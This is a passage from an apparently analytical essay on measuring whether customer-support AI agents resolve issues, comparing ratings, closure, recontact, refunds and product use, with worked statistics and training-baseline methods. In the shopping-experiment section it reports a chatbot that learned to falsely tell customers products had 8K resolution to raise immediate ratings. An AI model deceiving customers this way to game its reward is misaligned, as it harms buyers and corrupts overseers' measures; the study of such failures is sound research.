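A behavioural measure looks at what the customer does and compares it with their own earlier habits:

use ratio = uses in the seven days after the conversation / average weekly uses before the problem began

A customer who usually pays by card eight times a week, but only six times in the week after a support chat, has a ratio of later to earlier use of 0.75. The comparison period has to end when the problem began, not when the customer wrote in. Suppose someone opened a music app ten times a week for two weeks, couldn't open it for the next two, contacted support, and then opened it five times in a week. Averaging over all four earlier weeks gives five opens a week and a ratio of 1, while using only the two weeks before the fault gives ten a week and a ratio of 0.5.

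Use can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent:

- A skier gets a perfect answer about a lift-pass app in the last week of the season. The ratio is close to zero.
- An employee has to use the company's payroll system every day. The ratio stays at 1 whether the agent solved the problem or left the employee to find a clumsy way round it.
- A customer's login works again, but they had already moved to a cheaper competitor. The ratio is zero.
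- The agent honestly explains that the product can't do what the customer needs, and the customer stops using it. The ratio is zero after a good answer.

The company can correct for the season by dividing the customer's ratio of later to earlier use by the same ratio for similar customers who had no problem. If the skier's use fell from ten times a week to two, the ratio is 0.2. If other skiers' use fell to a quarter of its earlier level, the corrected ratio is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. This correction doesn't help with the employee who has no choice or the customer who has left.

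Money can also raise later use without solving the customer's problem. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on 1.5 million Uber riders whose trips had been late. The best apology included a coupon for a future trip, and some apologies did worse than sending nothing. According to VoxEU's *Why do we apologise?*, the researchers measured spending over the 84 days after the late ride, net of coupon costs. The messages could not fix the late ride, so any difference in later spending reflects goodwill rather than a solved problem. A support agent rewarded for later use would likewise get credit for giving out vouchers, so the company would at least have to subtract their cost.

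### How many conversations each signal can label

A signal can label a conversation only if both its presence and its absence are informative. Recontact meets this condition well because a customer can get back in touch after any conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in which customers rated 17% of 680,676 chats, most of them handled by people. After seven days, every chat could be scored on whether it had led to a recontact, and 43% had.

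Refunds and returns are informative about fewer conversations. If a customer wanted to change an email address, for example, the lack of a refund doesn't show whether the agent helped. Wen's model used 1.6 million Amazon support chats, and many of the action types it tried to predict each appeared in fewer than 1% of them. In Fang and colleagues' chatbot test, only about 7% of customers bought something they could later return.

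The use ratio is less informative when people use the product less often. If a customer uses it n times a week on average, at random moments, the chance of no use in a given week is e^(−n). This is 5% for three uses a week, so a week without use is a fairly strong sign of trouble. It is 37% for one use a week and 61% for one use every two weeks, so a week without use is very weak evidence of trouble for these customers. New customers have no earlier use to compare with.

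| Signal | Conversations it can label | When |
|---|---|---|
| Customer rating | Those that customers rate, which was 17% in Wang and colleagues' data | When the chat closes |
| Recontact | All, though silent failures get the wrong label | End of the window, such as seven days |
| Refund error | Those about an order or a payment, if the company can work out the amount due | Often day 0 for the amount due, the promised date for the payment |
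| Return | Those about an item the customer has bought or then buys | End of the return period, often weeks |
| State check | Those about something the company's systems can read | Minutes for an unlocked account, days for a payment |
| Use ratio | Those with customers who used the product several times a week | Seven days |

There are few published figures for the share of conversations that state checks and use ratios can label, and the share must vary a great deal between companies. A broadband supplier might have 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are about faults, 150 are about bills and 450 are general questions. If it can read the modem's status in 90% of the fault cases and work out the correct bill in all the billing cases, it can label 360 + 150 = 510 conversations, or 51%. A clothing shop would get far fewer labels from state checks and more from returns.

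### Companies that already use such records

There seem to be no published accounts of a support agent whose training reward comes from later refunds, returns or product use, though some companies use these kinds of records to check an agent's work.

The closest deployment is Keeta's, where Jiang and colleagues have an external model inspect the agent's live conversations around the clock, using the transcript, the order's status and the results of the agent's lookups. A low rating or a long chat can raise suspicion, but an independent review has to confirm each error. Their simulator includes pairs of test cases that differ only in the order record. The missing order is still on its way in one case and listed as delivered in the other, though the customer denies receiving it. An agent that gives everyone with a missing order the same answer or refund may therefore fail one of the two.

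Jiang and colleagues decided against training on an outcome reward, partly because customer satisfaction also depends on courier delays, the refund policy and the food. Refunds and returns would have much the same weakness, since a slow courier causes refunds as well as bad ratings.

Stoianov and colleagues did use records in the reward itself. They score their bank agent's answers on how many claims the retrieved evidence supports, and on how well the answers cover the supported claims in human operators' replies. The trained agent hallucinated in 8.6% of its text answers, the lowest rate among the versions they compared. They can use this reward to check a claim that a payment has been sent, but not a promise that one will arrive.

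*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) compares versions of a coding agent partly by whether its edits stay in the user's code. A support company could similarly compare versions of its agent by state checks or returns.

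## Whether recontact tracks resolution better than ratings and closure

Refund records and state checks apply only to some requests, so recontact is the one delayed outcome signal that a company can compute for nearly every conversation. The usual case for preferring it to the scores available when the chat closes goes as follows:

1. Ratings and closure depend on what the agent said and what the customer believed when the chat ended.
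2. Whether the customer writes again depends on whether the problem is gone.
3. Recontact is therefore closer to resolution than ratings or closure.

The claim about ratings has good support, while the claim about recontact is only partly true. The conclusion also depends on how strongly recontact responds to resolution. Let q be the share of conversations in which the agent solves the issue, a the share of unsolved issues that lead to a recontact, and b the share of solved issues that do. Then:

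repeat-contact rate = a × (1 − q) + b × q

If a and b stay fixed, solving 10 more issues in every 100 lowers the repeat-contact rate by 10 × (a − b) points. In the earlier example of 100 customers, 18 of the 30 with unsolved issues came back, and so did 6 of the 70 with solved issues. So a is 60% and b is about 9%, and the rate would fall by about 5 points. Recontact is a good measure if a is much larger than b and both are the same for every agent.

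### What a rating captures

The clearest test of ratings is the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, because the researchers knew whether each customer got what they needed. Their simulated marketplace offers three products in a category such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see all the details, but the customer has to ask for them. During training, a larger language model plays a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution. It talks to the chatbot, then buys one product or nothing.

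The simulated customer then picks the better of two such conversations, and the chatbot learns from the choice. The customer chooses right after the purchase decision for one version of the chatbot, and after the outcome is known for the other.

Liang and colleagues also scored the customer's actual outcome, which they call true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training but true utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. When it was trained on feedback given after the outcome, both rose. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate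 feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on later feedback correctly said that none did.

A simplified calculation shows why immediate feedback favours the false claim. Suppose that no television on offer has 8K resolution, but the chatbot's false claim leaves the customer 95% sure that one does. If a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1, the purchase seems worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 when the customer rates the chat, but turns out to be worth −1. With an honest chatbot, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0 at both times. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth immediately after the chat (0.9 against 0) and a lower one later (−1 against 0).

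In the study with 200 people, the two chatbots got nearly the same end-of-chat ratings, but average true utility was −0.16 for the chatbot that learned from immediate feedback and 0.43 for the one that learned from outcomes. Liang and colleagues found that people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get better results if they used the chatbot that learned from outcomes (p = 0.0005), but found no significant correlation among people who used the other chatbot (p = 0.47). Ratings thus seem to have been informative about results until a chatbot learned to raise them.

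Ratings do carry some information about resolution in ordinary use. Gartner's *How to Measure and Interpret First Contact Resolution (FCR)* (2024) says that customers whose issue takes one contact consistently report higher satisfaction than others. In a 2017 survey of people with complaints, reported by Retail TouchPoints, a third of those whose complaint took one contact were satisfied, compared with 28% after two and 14% after three or more. But two-thirds were not satisfied even when one contact was enough, so a low rating can reflect things other than an unsolved problem.

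Ratings therefore don't always depend only on the chat. If an agent unlocks an account and the customer logs in before rating the chat, the rating reflects the result.

### What closure captures

Closure without a human operator is an even weaker sign that the problem is solved, since the customer doesn't have to express any view. Gartner (2024) found that 73% of customers use self-service at some point when they need help, but it fully resolves only 14% of issues. CXM's *Data Reveals Most Support Issues Are Closed But Not Resolved* reports that only 42% of customers leave a support interaction confident that their issue is fully resolved. These surveys cover many kinds of service besides AI agents, and they record the views of customers, who may be wrong about whether an issue was resolved in either direction.

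Stoianov and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a trial they ran before their main test. For nine days, they randomly assigned 19,118 bank customers to the old rule-based bot or one of four new agents. Professional assessors then reviewed 800 conversations from each of the three agents that the researchers had trained.

| How the agent learned | Closed without an operator | Critical errors |
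|---|---|---|
| From examples by a stronger model | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| From a reward that included matching operators' style | 78.6% | 2.8% |
| From a reward for well-supported claims (the version later released) | 84.4% | 0.9% |

Closure rate correctly ranked the best agent first. But the agent that copied a stronger model had a much higher closure rate than the one that matched operators' style, although their error rates were about the same. The best agent made less than a third as many critical errors as the agent that copied, yet its closure rate was only about two points higher. A reward based on closure would have done little to reduce those errors in training.

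Recontact produces fewer false successes than closure. Closure counts every conversation without an operator as a success, including those that failed. Recontact changes some of these false successes to failures and can't add new ones. But it also counts some solved issues as failures because the customer wrote again anyway. In the example of 100 customers, if no operator took part, recontact corrects 18 labels and makes 6 wrong. It would do worse than closure if b × q were larger than a × (1 − q), which could happen if the company solves most issues and counts new contacts about any topic.

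### Why customers write again

Customers choose whether to contact support again, and an unsolved problem is only one reason they might. A repeat contact therefore does not necessarily mean that the problem remains. *Understanding Customer Retrials in Call Centers* (Hu, Allon and Bassamboo, 2022) uses call records to model how customers on hold decide whether to hang up and how those off the phone decide whether to try again. The records came from a bank's contact centre, according to *New Research Identifies Service Frameworks to Improve Customer Service* (Luce, 2023). The bank's system moved waiting callers through queues for three groups of staff of different quality, which let the researchers separate the effect of good service from that of a quick answer.

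Better service quality and faster answering both reduced repeat calls. Private customers responded more to quality and less to speed than business customers did. The effect of quality supports the premise that recontact tracks resolution, because better service presumably solves more problems. The effect of speed counts against it, since how long the phone rings doesn't affect whether the answer is right. An AI agent replies almost at once, so speed may matter less there, except when the agent hands customers to a human queue.

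Recontact also differs from the delayed feedback in the shopping experiment, where Liang and colleagues told every buyer how the purchase had turned out and then asked for a new rating. After a support chat, customers have to discover the result themselves and then decide whether to write again, and what the agent said can influence both steps. If the agent wrongly says that nothing more can be done, the customer may not try again. The shopping experiment is therefore better evidence for checking the result directly than for counting recontacts.

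### Human agents with an AI assistant at Alibaba

The largest experiment to measure both ratings and recontact is by Ni and colleagues at Taobao. It covered 5,940 human support agents, all with less than a year in the job, who handled after-sales issues such as refunds, exchanges and shipping fees. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen 2,895 of them an AI assistant and left the other 3,045 with their usual tools. The researchers also had data from the four weeks before.

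The assistant worked only at the start of a chat, where it suggested a diagnosis and a solution. The agent could send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it, so a human sent every reply. Agents with access used its suggestions in 21.5% of their chats. The two groups handled 2.56 million chats, and customers rated about 15% of them, giving 3.49 stars on average. In 38% of chats, the customer came back with the same issue within three days.

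Because many agents ignored the assistant, Ni and colleagues give two estimates. The effect of access is the difference in outcomes between everyone who had the assistant and everyone who didn't. The effect of use is that difference divided by the increase that access caused in the share of chats where agents used a suggestion. Access raised ratings by 0.042 stars and use by 22.8 percentage points, so the effect of use on ratings is 0.042 / 0.228 = 0.184 stars.

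| Effect on | Rating, in stars | Dissatisfied customers (one or two stars), in points | Recontact within three days, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, from access | +0.042 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| All agents, from use | +0.184 | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| Lowest-rated fifth of agents, from access | +0.812 | −21.5 | 0.0 |
| Second fifth | +0.185 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Middle fifth | +0.076 | −2.1 | −0.2 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.024 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
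| Highest-rated fifth | −0.283 | +7.0 | +0.9 |

The changes in ratings and dissatisfaction are statistically significant except in the fourth quintile of agents. For recontact, only the rise among the highest-rated agents is significant. The estimated change in recontact across all agents is zero, with a standard error of 0.2 points, so access probably changed recontact by no more than about 0.4 points in either direction. Dissatisfaction fell by 3.4% of its earlier level. The same proportional fall in recontact would have been 1.3 points, which an experiment of this size would have detected.

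One reading of this result, which Ni and colleagues favour, is that the assistant made chats quicker and more pleasant but solved no more problems. Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer did not change, so an agent who diagnosed a problem better still had the same remedies. On this reading, recontact measured resolution accurately and ratings were misleading.

The other possibility is that recontact responds too weakly to resolution to show an improvement. About three-quarters of the chats concerned refunds, and some customers may return to ask about a refund in progress however well the agent explained it. By the formula at the start of the section, a change in recontact of at most 0.4 points means that resolution changed by less than one point if a − b is 50%, but it could have risen by up to four points if a − b is 10%.

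The first interpretation seems more likely, mainly because the rules stayed the same. The experiment can't confirm it because it didn't separately measure whether customers got their refunds or exchanges.

The highest-rated agents got worse on both measures. Using the assistant raised their recontact rate by 4.1 points, and nearly all of the increase came from customers who returned within ten minutes (3.5 points). The rise between ten minutes and three days was 0.7 points and not significant. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted these agents' routines. Agents handle several chats at once, and the top group spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Some of the quick recontacts may therefore have come from customers who lost patience with a slow agent, not from customers who got a wrong answer.

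The estimates for each group of agents may also be exaggerated. Ni and colleagues sorted agents by their ratings in the month before the test, when each had about 37 ratings on average. With so few, some agents land in the bottom fifth through bad luck and would improve the next month without any assistant, while some in the top fifth would decline. Comparing each group with similar agents who had no assistant would remove this effect, but the published regressions include no separate time trend for each fifth. The lowest-rated agents with the assistant rose 0.80 stars, from 2.18 to 2.98, and the estimated effect is 0.81, which attributes the whole rise to the assistant. Recontact is less affected by this problem because the researchers did not sort agents by it.

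### An autonomous agent at a bank

In the main test by Stoianov and colleagues, the AI agent wrote the replies itself. For eight days, the bank randomly sent 45% of eligible customers to its old rule-based bot and another 45% to the new agent, which answered questions about a referral programme. This gave 17,552 conversations with the old bot and 17,745 with the new agent. Alongside the 17.5-point rise in closure described in the first section, repeat contact fell at every window:

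| Window | Old bot | New agent | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25.6% | 21.9% | 3.7 |
| 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% | 5.2 |
| Five days | 42.7% | 39.8% | 2.9 |

The agent was not rewarded in training for reducing repeat contacts, so their fall is better evidence of improved resolution than it would be if the agent had been. However, the comparison covers the whole system, including a rewritten knowledge base and new tools, so the trained model may not account for all of the fall.

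Stoianov and colleagues never define a repeat contact, but their other figures suggest what it includes. With the old bot, operators spent 109.7 seconds per conversation and 134.1 seconds per customer, which implies about 1.22 conversations per customer. At that rate, at most 18% of conversations in the test can have led to another one (0.22 / 1.22), yet the reported repeat-contact rate is already 25.6% after 24 hours. If both averages cover the same conversations, the repeat-contact rate must include contacts that the test did not count as referral conversations, probably ones about other banking matters.

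The number of conversations supports the same conclusion. If the share of conversations that led to another referral conversation had been 5.2 percentage points lower for the new agent, its customers should have started roughly 900 fewer referral conversations than the old bot's, but they started 193 more. The fall may reflect real recontacts, if customers whom the old bot had failed tried again through another route, or much of it may have little to do with referral questions. It is hard to tell which without contacts matched by issue.

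One explanation for the smaller difference at five days is that a longer window includes more unrelated contacts, in similar numbers on both sides. This shrinks the difference slightly, because an unrelated contact only changes the count for a conversation that has had no repeat contact yet, and the new agent had more such conversations.

Based on the published rates, dilution accounts for only about 0.7 points of the 2.3-point drop in the gap between the two systems' repeat-contact rates. After 48 hours, 65.9% of the old bot's conversations had led to no repeat contact, and 13.1% of those led to one by day five. If the same share of the new agent's remaining 71.1% had led to a repeat contact, its five-day rate would have been 38.2%, 4.5 points below the old bot's. The actual gap was 2.9 points.

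The rest comes from extra contacts between day two and day five, when 15.3% of the new agent's remaining conversations led to a repeat contact, against 13.1% for the old bot. With about 12,000 conversations remaining for each, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The most natural explanation is that customers postpone contact. According to the agent's knowledge base, a customer's status in the programme updates within 96 hours of meeting all the requirements. A customer who hears this has little reason to write for four days, but good reason to write after that if nothing has changed. This could happen because a correct answer was followed by a late update or because the answer was wrong. Stoianov and colleagues describe how an agent could mistake the 96 hours for the deadline for paying the bonus. A window of ten days or more would show whether the difference keeps shrinking.

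**Comparison with expert review.** As the first section described, assessors found far fewer errors in the new agent's conversations, while customers' ratings did not change significantly. Judged against the assessors' findings, recontact and closure both moved in the right direction and ratings did not, so the test doesn't show that recontact is better than closure. Recontact does provide a check on the large rise in closure. If the new agent had simply turned customers away, many would probably have come back, and the repeat-contact rate would have risen.

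### Customers who give up

The main objection to recontact is silent failure, where customers give up without contacting support again. The data on how common this is come mostly from surveys. In Gartner's *Adapting to the Customer Service Preferences of Gen Z and Millennials* (2023), 38% of Gen Z and millennial customers said they would probably give up on an issue if they couldn't resolve it through self-service. *For Younger Consumers, It's Self-Service or Nothing* (destinationCRM, 2023) gives the figure for baby boomers as 11%. These are customers' predictions about themselves, and they may behave differently when the issue is a missing $200 refund. CXM describes a survey about past behaviour, in which over 30% said they had walked away after a single support experience that left the problem wholly or partly unresolved.

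In the example of 100 customers, the agent solves 70 issues and 64 of those customers stay quiet. If 11% of the 30 customers with unsolved issues give up, there are about 3 silent failures, and 95% of the quiet customers had their issue solved. If 38% give up, there are about 11 silent failures, and the share falls to 85%. In both cases silence is a better sign of resolution than closure, since only 70 of the 100 issues were solved. But at 38%, about one in seven conversations that a recontact reward counts as successes would be failures.

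Some customers who appear not to have made contact again have only switched channels. In a survey by Gartner (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a bad experience with one. In their most recent service interaction, customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own chatbot. The company has no record of those outside conversations to match with its own chats. According to Gartner, most support organisations look at only one channel when they measure first-contact resolution, so they would also miss a follow-up phone call.

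Silent failures matter less in a randomized comparison than these figures suggest, because both agents get a similar mix of patient and impatient customers. Silent failures make a true difference in resolution look smaller, but they don't reverse it unless one agent makes customers more likely to give up. Suppose that in the bank test, half of the issues stayed unsolved with both agents and only customers with unsolved issues wrote again. For 48-hour repeat contact to fall as it did, the share of those customers who gave up would have had to rise from 32% with the old agent to 42% with the new one. That is possible, but it would be odd for customers to give up more often with an agent that made far fewer errors.

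Ratings can reveal some silent failures that recontact misses, because an angry customer may leave one star and never return. A company that collects both could count conversations with one or two stars and no recontact, but only among the minority of customers who leave ratings. Later product use might reveal other silent failures. Customer Experience Dive reports that more than half of Gen Z and millennial customers in the same Gartner study said they would use a product less after failing to resolve an issue through self-service.

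### What the three experiments support together

| | Ni and colleagues | Stoianov and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the replies | Human agents, some with AI drafts | An AI agent | An AI chatbot |
| Ratings when the chat ended | Slightly higher with the assistant | No significant change | Nearly the same for both versions |
| Later measure | Same-issue recontact, three days | Repeat contact, probably about anything | A new rating once buyers knew the result |
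| Change in the later measure | None | Fell | Much better for the version that learned from outcomes |
| Separate evidence of the result | None | Expert review of the conversations | Known exactly |

In all three experiments, end-of-chat ratings either changed when the result did not or stayed the same when it did. This is fairly strong evidence against relying on ratings, since it comes from human agents, an autonomous agent and a chatbot whose results the researchers knew exactly. The evidence that recontact does better is weaker. Only the bank test compares recontact with another measure of quality, and it is a single comparison between two systems with an undefined measure. It modestly supports using recontact alongside ratings when a company chooses between two versions of an agent.

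Training needs a label for single conversations, but none of the experiments tests recontact as one. A company could do so by combining the follow-up survey suggested earlier for estimating silent failures with a check of its own records. With a verdict on perhaps 2,000 randomly chosen conversations, it could estimate a and b for recontact, and the matching figures for low ratings and handoffs. This would be expensive, but the company would need to repeat it only when the agent or its customers changed substantially.

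## Other causes of recontact

The formula for the repeat-contact rate uses a, the share of unsolved issues that lead to a recontact, and b, the share of solved issues that do. Both depend on what the customer wanted, who the customer is and what else went wrong that week, and so does the share of issues that an agent can solve. When these factors differ between the conversations a company compares, they are confounders, and the agent gets credit or blame for differences in recontact that its behaviour did not cause.

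### What else brings customers back

The type of issue probably matters most. In *Contact Complexity in Customer Service* (2024), researchers read 200 contacts that their model had scored as very complex and 200 it had scored as very simple. The complex ones ended in a solution 26% of the time and the simple ones 85%. If customers contact support again after 60% of unsolved contacts and 9% of solved ones, as in the example of 100 customers, that gap alone would produce repeat-contact rates of about 47% for complex contacts and 17% for simple ones.

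Some recontacts have causes outside the chat. A courier may lose a parcel after the agent correctly said it was on its way, or a broadband outage may bring back every customer whose router the agent repaired the day before. Some customers write again just to make sure, while others never write again. Recontact also depends on how easy it is to reach the company. In the contact-centre model of *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can predict the effects of changes to a company, callers hang up when the wait exceeds their patience. They then either call again, with a probability that depends on the type of call, or give up. A company that understaffs its phones could therefore record fewer recontacts without solving more problems.

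In Call Centre Helper's *What is A Repeat Call?*, a worker at a large wireless carrier says the carrier counts any call back within three days against the worker, even when the customer calls about something else. The score can affect pay and eventually lead to dismissal. The worker also says that problems stay unsolved only when callers can't verify their details. This is one person's account, and perhaps a self-serving one, but an AI agent that has to check identities would face the same difficulty.

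The human operator who takes over a chat also influences whether the customer makes contact again. In the Taobao experiment by Wang and colleagues, an AI agent handled standard requests under human supervision. The researchers matched each of its chats with a similar one that a human handled alone, and compared recontact about the same issue within seven days.

| How the agent's part ended | Share of its chats | Difference in recontact, in points |
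|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software found the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | +0.4 |
| Monitoring software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +6.0 |
| The supervisor stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | −3.2 |
| No handoff | 35.0% | −0.6 |

Only the rise among frustrated customers is statistically significant at the 5% level. Operators who took over those chats sent fewer messages than after a technical handoff (8.9 versus 10.0) and offered solutions less readily. The extra recontacts could therefore come from the agent's mistakes, from the operators' lower effort, or from customers who would have been hard to satisfy anyway. Matching can't separate these causes, because the software sorted the chats by what happened after the agent started work, and a similar-looking customer in the comparison group may never have been frustrated.

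### Better on both types, worse overall

A company might replace one version of its agent with another just as the mix of requests changes, perhaps because it moved simple password resets to a web page or launched the new version just before Christmas.

| | Password requests | Missing parcels | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, share of requests | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Old version, recontact | 12% | 55% | 20.6% |
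| New version, share of requests | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| New version, recontact | 10% | 50% | 30% |

The old version's overall recontact rate is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 55 = 20.6%, and the new version's is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30%. The new version has a lower rate for both kinds of request, but its overall rate is almost ten points higher because more of its requests are the kind that often leads to recontact. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

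Applying both versions' rates to the same mix corrects for this. With the old mix, the new version would have a rate of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18%, 2.6 points lower than the old version's. With the new mix, the old version would have a rate of 33.5%, 3.5 points higher than the new version's. The new version does better with any mix, but the size of the improvement depends on the mix chosen.

Adjustment works only for differences that the company has recorded. "Missing parcel" covers a parcel one day late and a parcel three weeks late, and if the new version got more of the very late ones, the adjusted comparison would still be unfair to it. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, make this point about customer service, tutoring and counselling. Comparing conversations about the same issue is a common remedy,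 but it doesn't account for anything missing from the records, such as the client's state of mind.

### One customer, one reply

A related problem arises earlier, when GRPO computes an advantage during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the group of attempts as the baseline, meaning the score a typical attempt would get. All the attempts answer the same request, so the request's difficulty cancels out.

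A customer with a missing parcel receives one reply and then does or doesn't write again. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what the same customer would have done after a different reply. A method that computes a reply's advantage by subtracting its group's mean reward can't learn from this single reply, because the reward equals the mean and the advantage is always zero. Sending the customer other replies later doesn't help either. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) notes that showing a person one recommended item changes the person's state, so the next item is shown in a different situation.

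A company could group four customers who all ask where their parcel is. If one parcel arrives that afternoon and the other three never do, the reply to the lucky customer gets a positive advantage even if it was the worst of the four. Over very many groups, such luck should average out. The model picks its words partly at random, so among customers who sent the same request, only chance decides who gets which reply. Differences between customers' issues therefore add noise to this kind of training but no systematic error, provided that the replies come from the version of the model being trained.

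That protection disappears when a company trains on the logs of human operators. Operators choose their replies after seeing things the model can't, so their choices are tied to the difficulty of the case. Zhang and colleagues give the example of agents saying "you're welcome" after clients thank them, which correlates with good outcomes but doesn't cause them.

### Predicting recontact from the request

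One substitute for the group is a model that predicts how likely this customer is to stay quiet. It uses the customer's first message and account history, and the company trains it on past conversations. If the reward is 1 when no recontact occurs within the window and 0 when one does, then:

advantage = reward − predicted chance of no recontact

For the new version in the table, the chance of no recontact is 90% for a password request and 50% for a missing parcel. If the customer doesn't make contact again, the reward is +0.1 for a password request and +0.5 for a parcel request. If they do, it is −0.9 and −0.5. If a single average of 70% were subtracted instead, replies about parcels would average −0.2 and replies about passwords +0.2, regardless of quality.

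Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) explain in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that such a baseline doesn't bias training if it depends only on what was known before the agent acted. A bad prediction slows learning, but the updates still point in the right direction on average. The requirement is much stricter when comparing two versions, because any difference the prediction misses directly affects the result.

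Using a separate average for each of the two request types lowers the variance of the reward by only 19%. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 around a single average, and the mean of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17, around separate averages. Most of the noise remains because customers with the same type of request still differ a lot.

Later information can remove more of the noise from other causes. Mesnard and colleagues use the example of Alice, who plays football badly but wins because Megan, a teammate she doesn't know, is excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce all of Alice's moves. The baseline may include Megan's skill in hindsight, although it wasn't known beforehand, because Alice's play didn't cause it. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) proves a similar result for outside processes that partly drive the outcome, such as network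 bandwidth when a program streams video.

In customer support, a baseline could use the courier's record of whether a missing parcel arrived. Suppose half of the missing parcels turn up within two days, and 20% of those customers write again, against 80% of the others. Including the arrival in the baseline reduces the variance to 0.125, about 40% below its starting value. This works only if the agent had no influence on the arrival. If the agent can chase the courier or order a replacement, it may be partly responsible for the arrival, and the baseline would remove its credit for that.

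### Assigning customers at random

A company can compare two versions by randomly assigning customers to them. Both versions then face the same mix of issues, habits, late parcels and outages on average, including differences that nobody recorded. Alibaba randomized by worker. Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) randomized by customer at the technology company T-Tech, and the same operators took the handoffs from both groups (*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*).

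When the outcome is recontact, randomly assigning customers to a version of the agent is better than randomly assigning conversations. If each conversation were assigned separately, a customer could get the old version on Monday and the new one on Wednesday. The new version would then be handling a problem left over from the old one, and perhaps a customer who was already frustrated.

A randomized test of two agent versions can mislead if one version affects the other's customers, which can happen when both hand off chats to the same queue of operators. If the new version hands off many more chats, the old version's customers also wait longer, and some of them give up and write again later. The old version's recontact rate is then higher than it would have been alone.

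The main limitation is that the result is one average per version. A company can use it to choose which version to release, but not which of 50,000 replies to reinforce. The comparison also needs many conversations. A standard rule of thumb, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is 16 × p × (1 − p) / d² conversations per version, where p is the recontact rate and d is the difference. Detecting the fall from 20.6% to 18% takes about 3,700 conversations per version, and detecting a fall of half a percentage point from 20% takes about 100,000. Improvements between successive training steps are likely to be closer to the smaller of these falls.

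When randomization isn't possible, knowing how conversations were allocated can be enough for a fair comparison. Zhang and colleagues studied a crisis text line where counsellors chose their shifts, but the platform assigned conversations at random within each shift. Conversations reached a proper close 75% of the time between midnight and 6 a.m. and 68% of the time between noon and 6 p.m., so a counsellor who worked nights would tend to look better. Comparing counsellors only within the same shift removes this advantage. A support company that runs a new version only at night can't make this comparison, because no other version runs during those hours.

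### Reweighting logged conversations

A company with a large archive might prefer to reuse it. The idea is to give each old conversation a weight according to how much more, or less, likely the new policy would be to act as the old one did:

weight = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose the agent can answer a missing-parcel request by checking the courier's record or by asking the customer to wait. The old policy checked 20% of the time, and the new one would check 80% of the time. In 1,000 logged chats, the agent checked the record for 200 customers, 40% of whom wrote again, and asked 800 to wait, 60% of whom wrote again. The checked chats get a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and the others 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The weighted recontact rate is (80 × 4 + 480 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 44%, which estimates the new policy's recontact rate without trying it on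 customers.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted conversations now dominate it. The effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 308 here instead of 1,000.

In *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019) describe Microsoft's virtual support agent, which chose between ready-made solutions and clarifying questions. They consider a common way of exploring, in which the system takes its preferred action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 20 actions. They calculate that for a new policy that agrees with the old one half of the time and otherwise acts at random, 1,000 logged conversations give an effective sample size of about 10. Keeping the new policy close to the old one raised the effective sample size fivefold,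 with little change in the average reward.

When an agent writes its own text, the action is a whole reply, and its weight is the product of the ratios for every token. According to *VESPO* (2026), the variance of this product grows exponentially with the reply's length. If each token in a 100-token reply were 5% more likely under the new policy, the weight would be about 130. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) measured the ratios on competition mathematics, comparing a model's first attempts with its attempts after feedback. The average logarithm of the ratio was 0.13 per token but 142 per answer, which is a weight of more than 10^61. Support replies are much shorter than these answers, but reweighting them token by token still looks unworkable unless the two policies are almost identical.

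There are two ways to reduce the problem. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) also counts each logged outcome towards similar sentences, which reduces the variance but assumes that similar wording has similar effects. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) ignores the wording and reweights only two choices, the tool and the style of the reply. The probabilities of these choices hadn't been recorded, so the paper uses a trained model to estimate them. The estimates for the tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average, and the paper doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of long-term results. A support agent's choices might similarly be to look up the record, refund, refuse or hand off. It would be better for a company to record the probability of each at the time, because estimating it afterwards is error-prone.

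Reweighting also works only if the old policy has tried every action that the new one might take. If the old agent handed off every disputed refund, the archive contains no evidence of what happens when an agent settles them, so reweighting can't estimate it.

### Simulated customers

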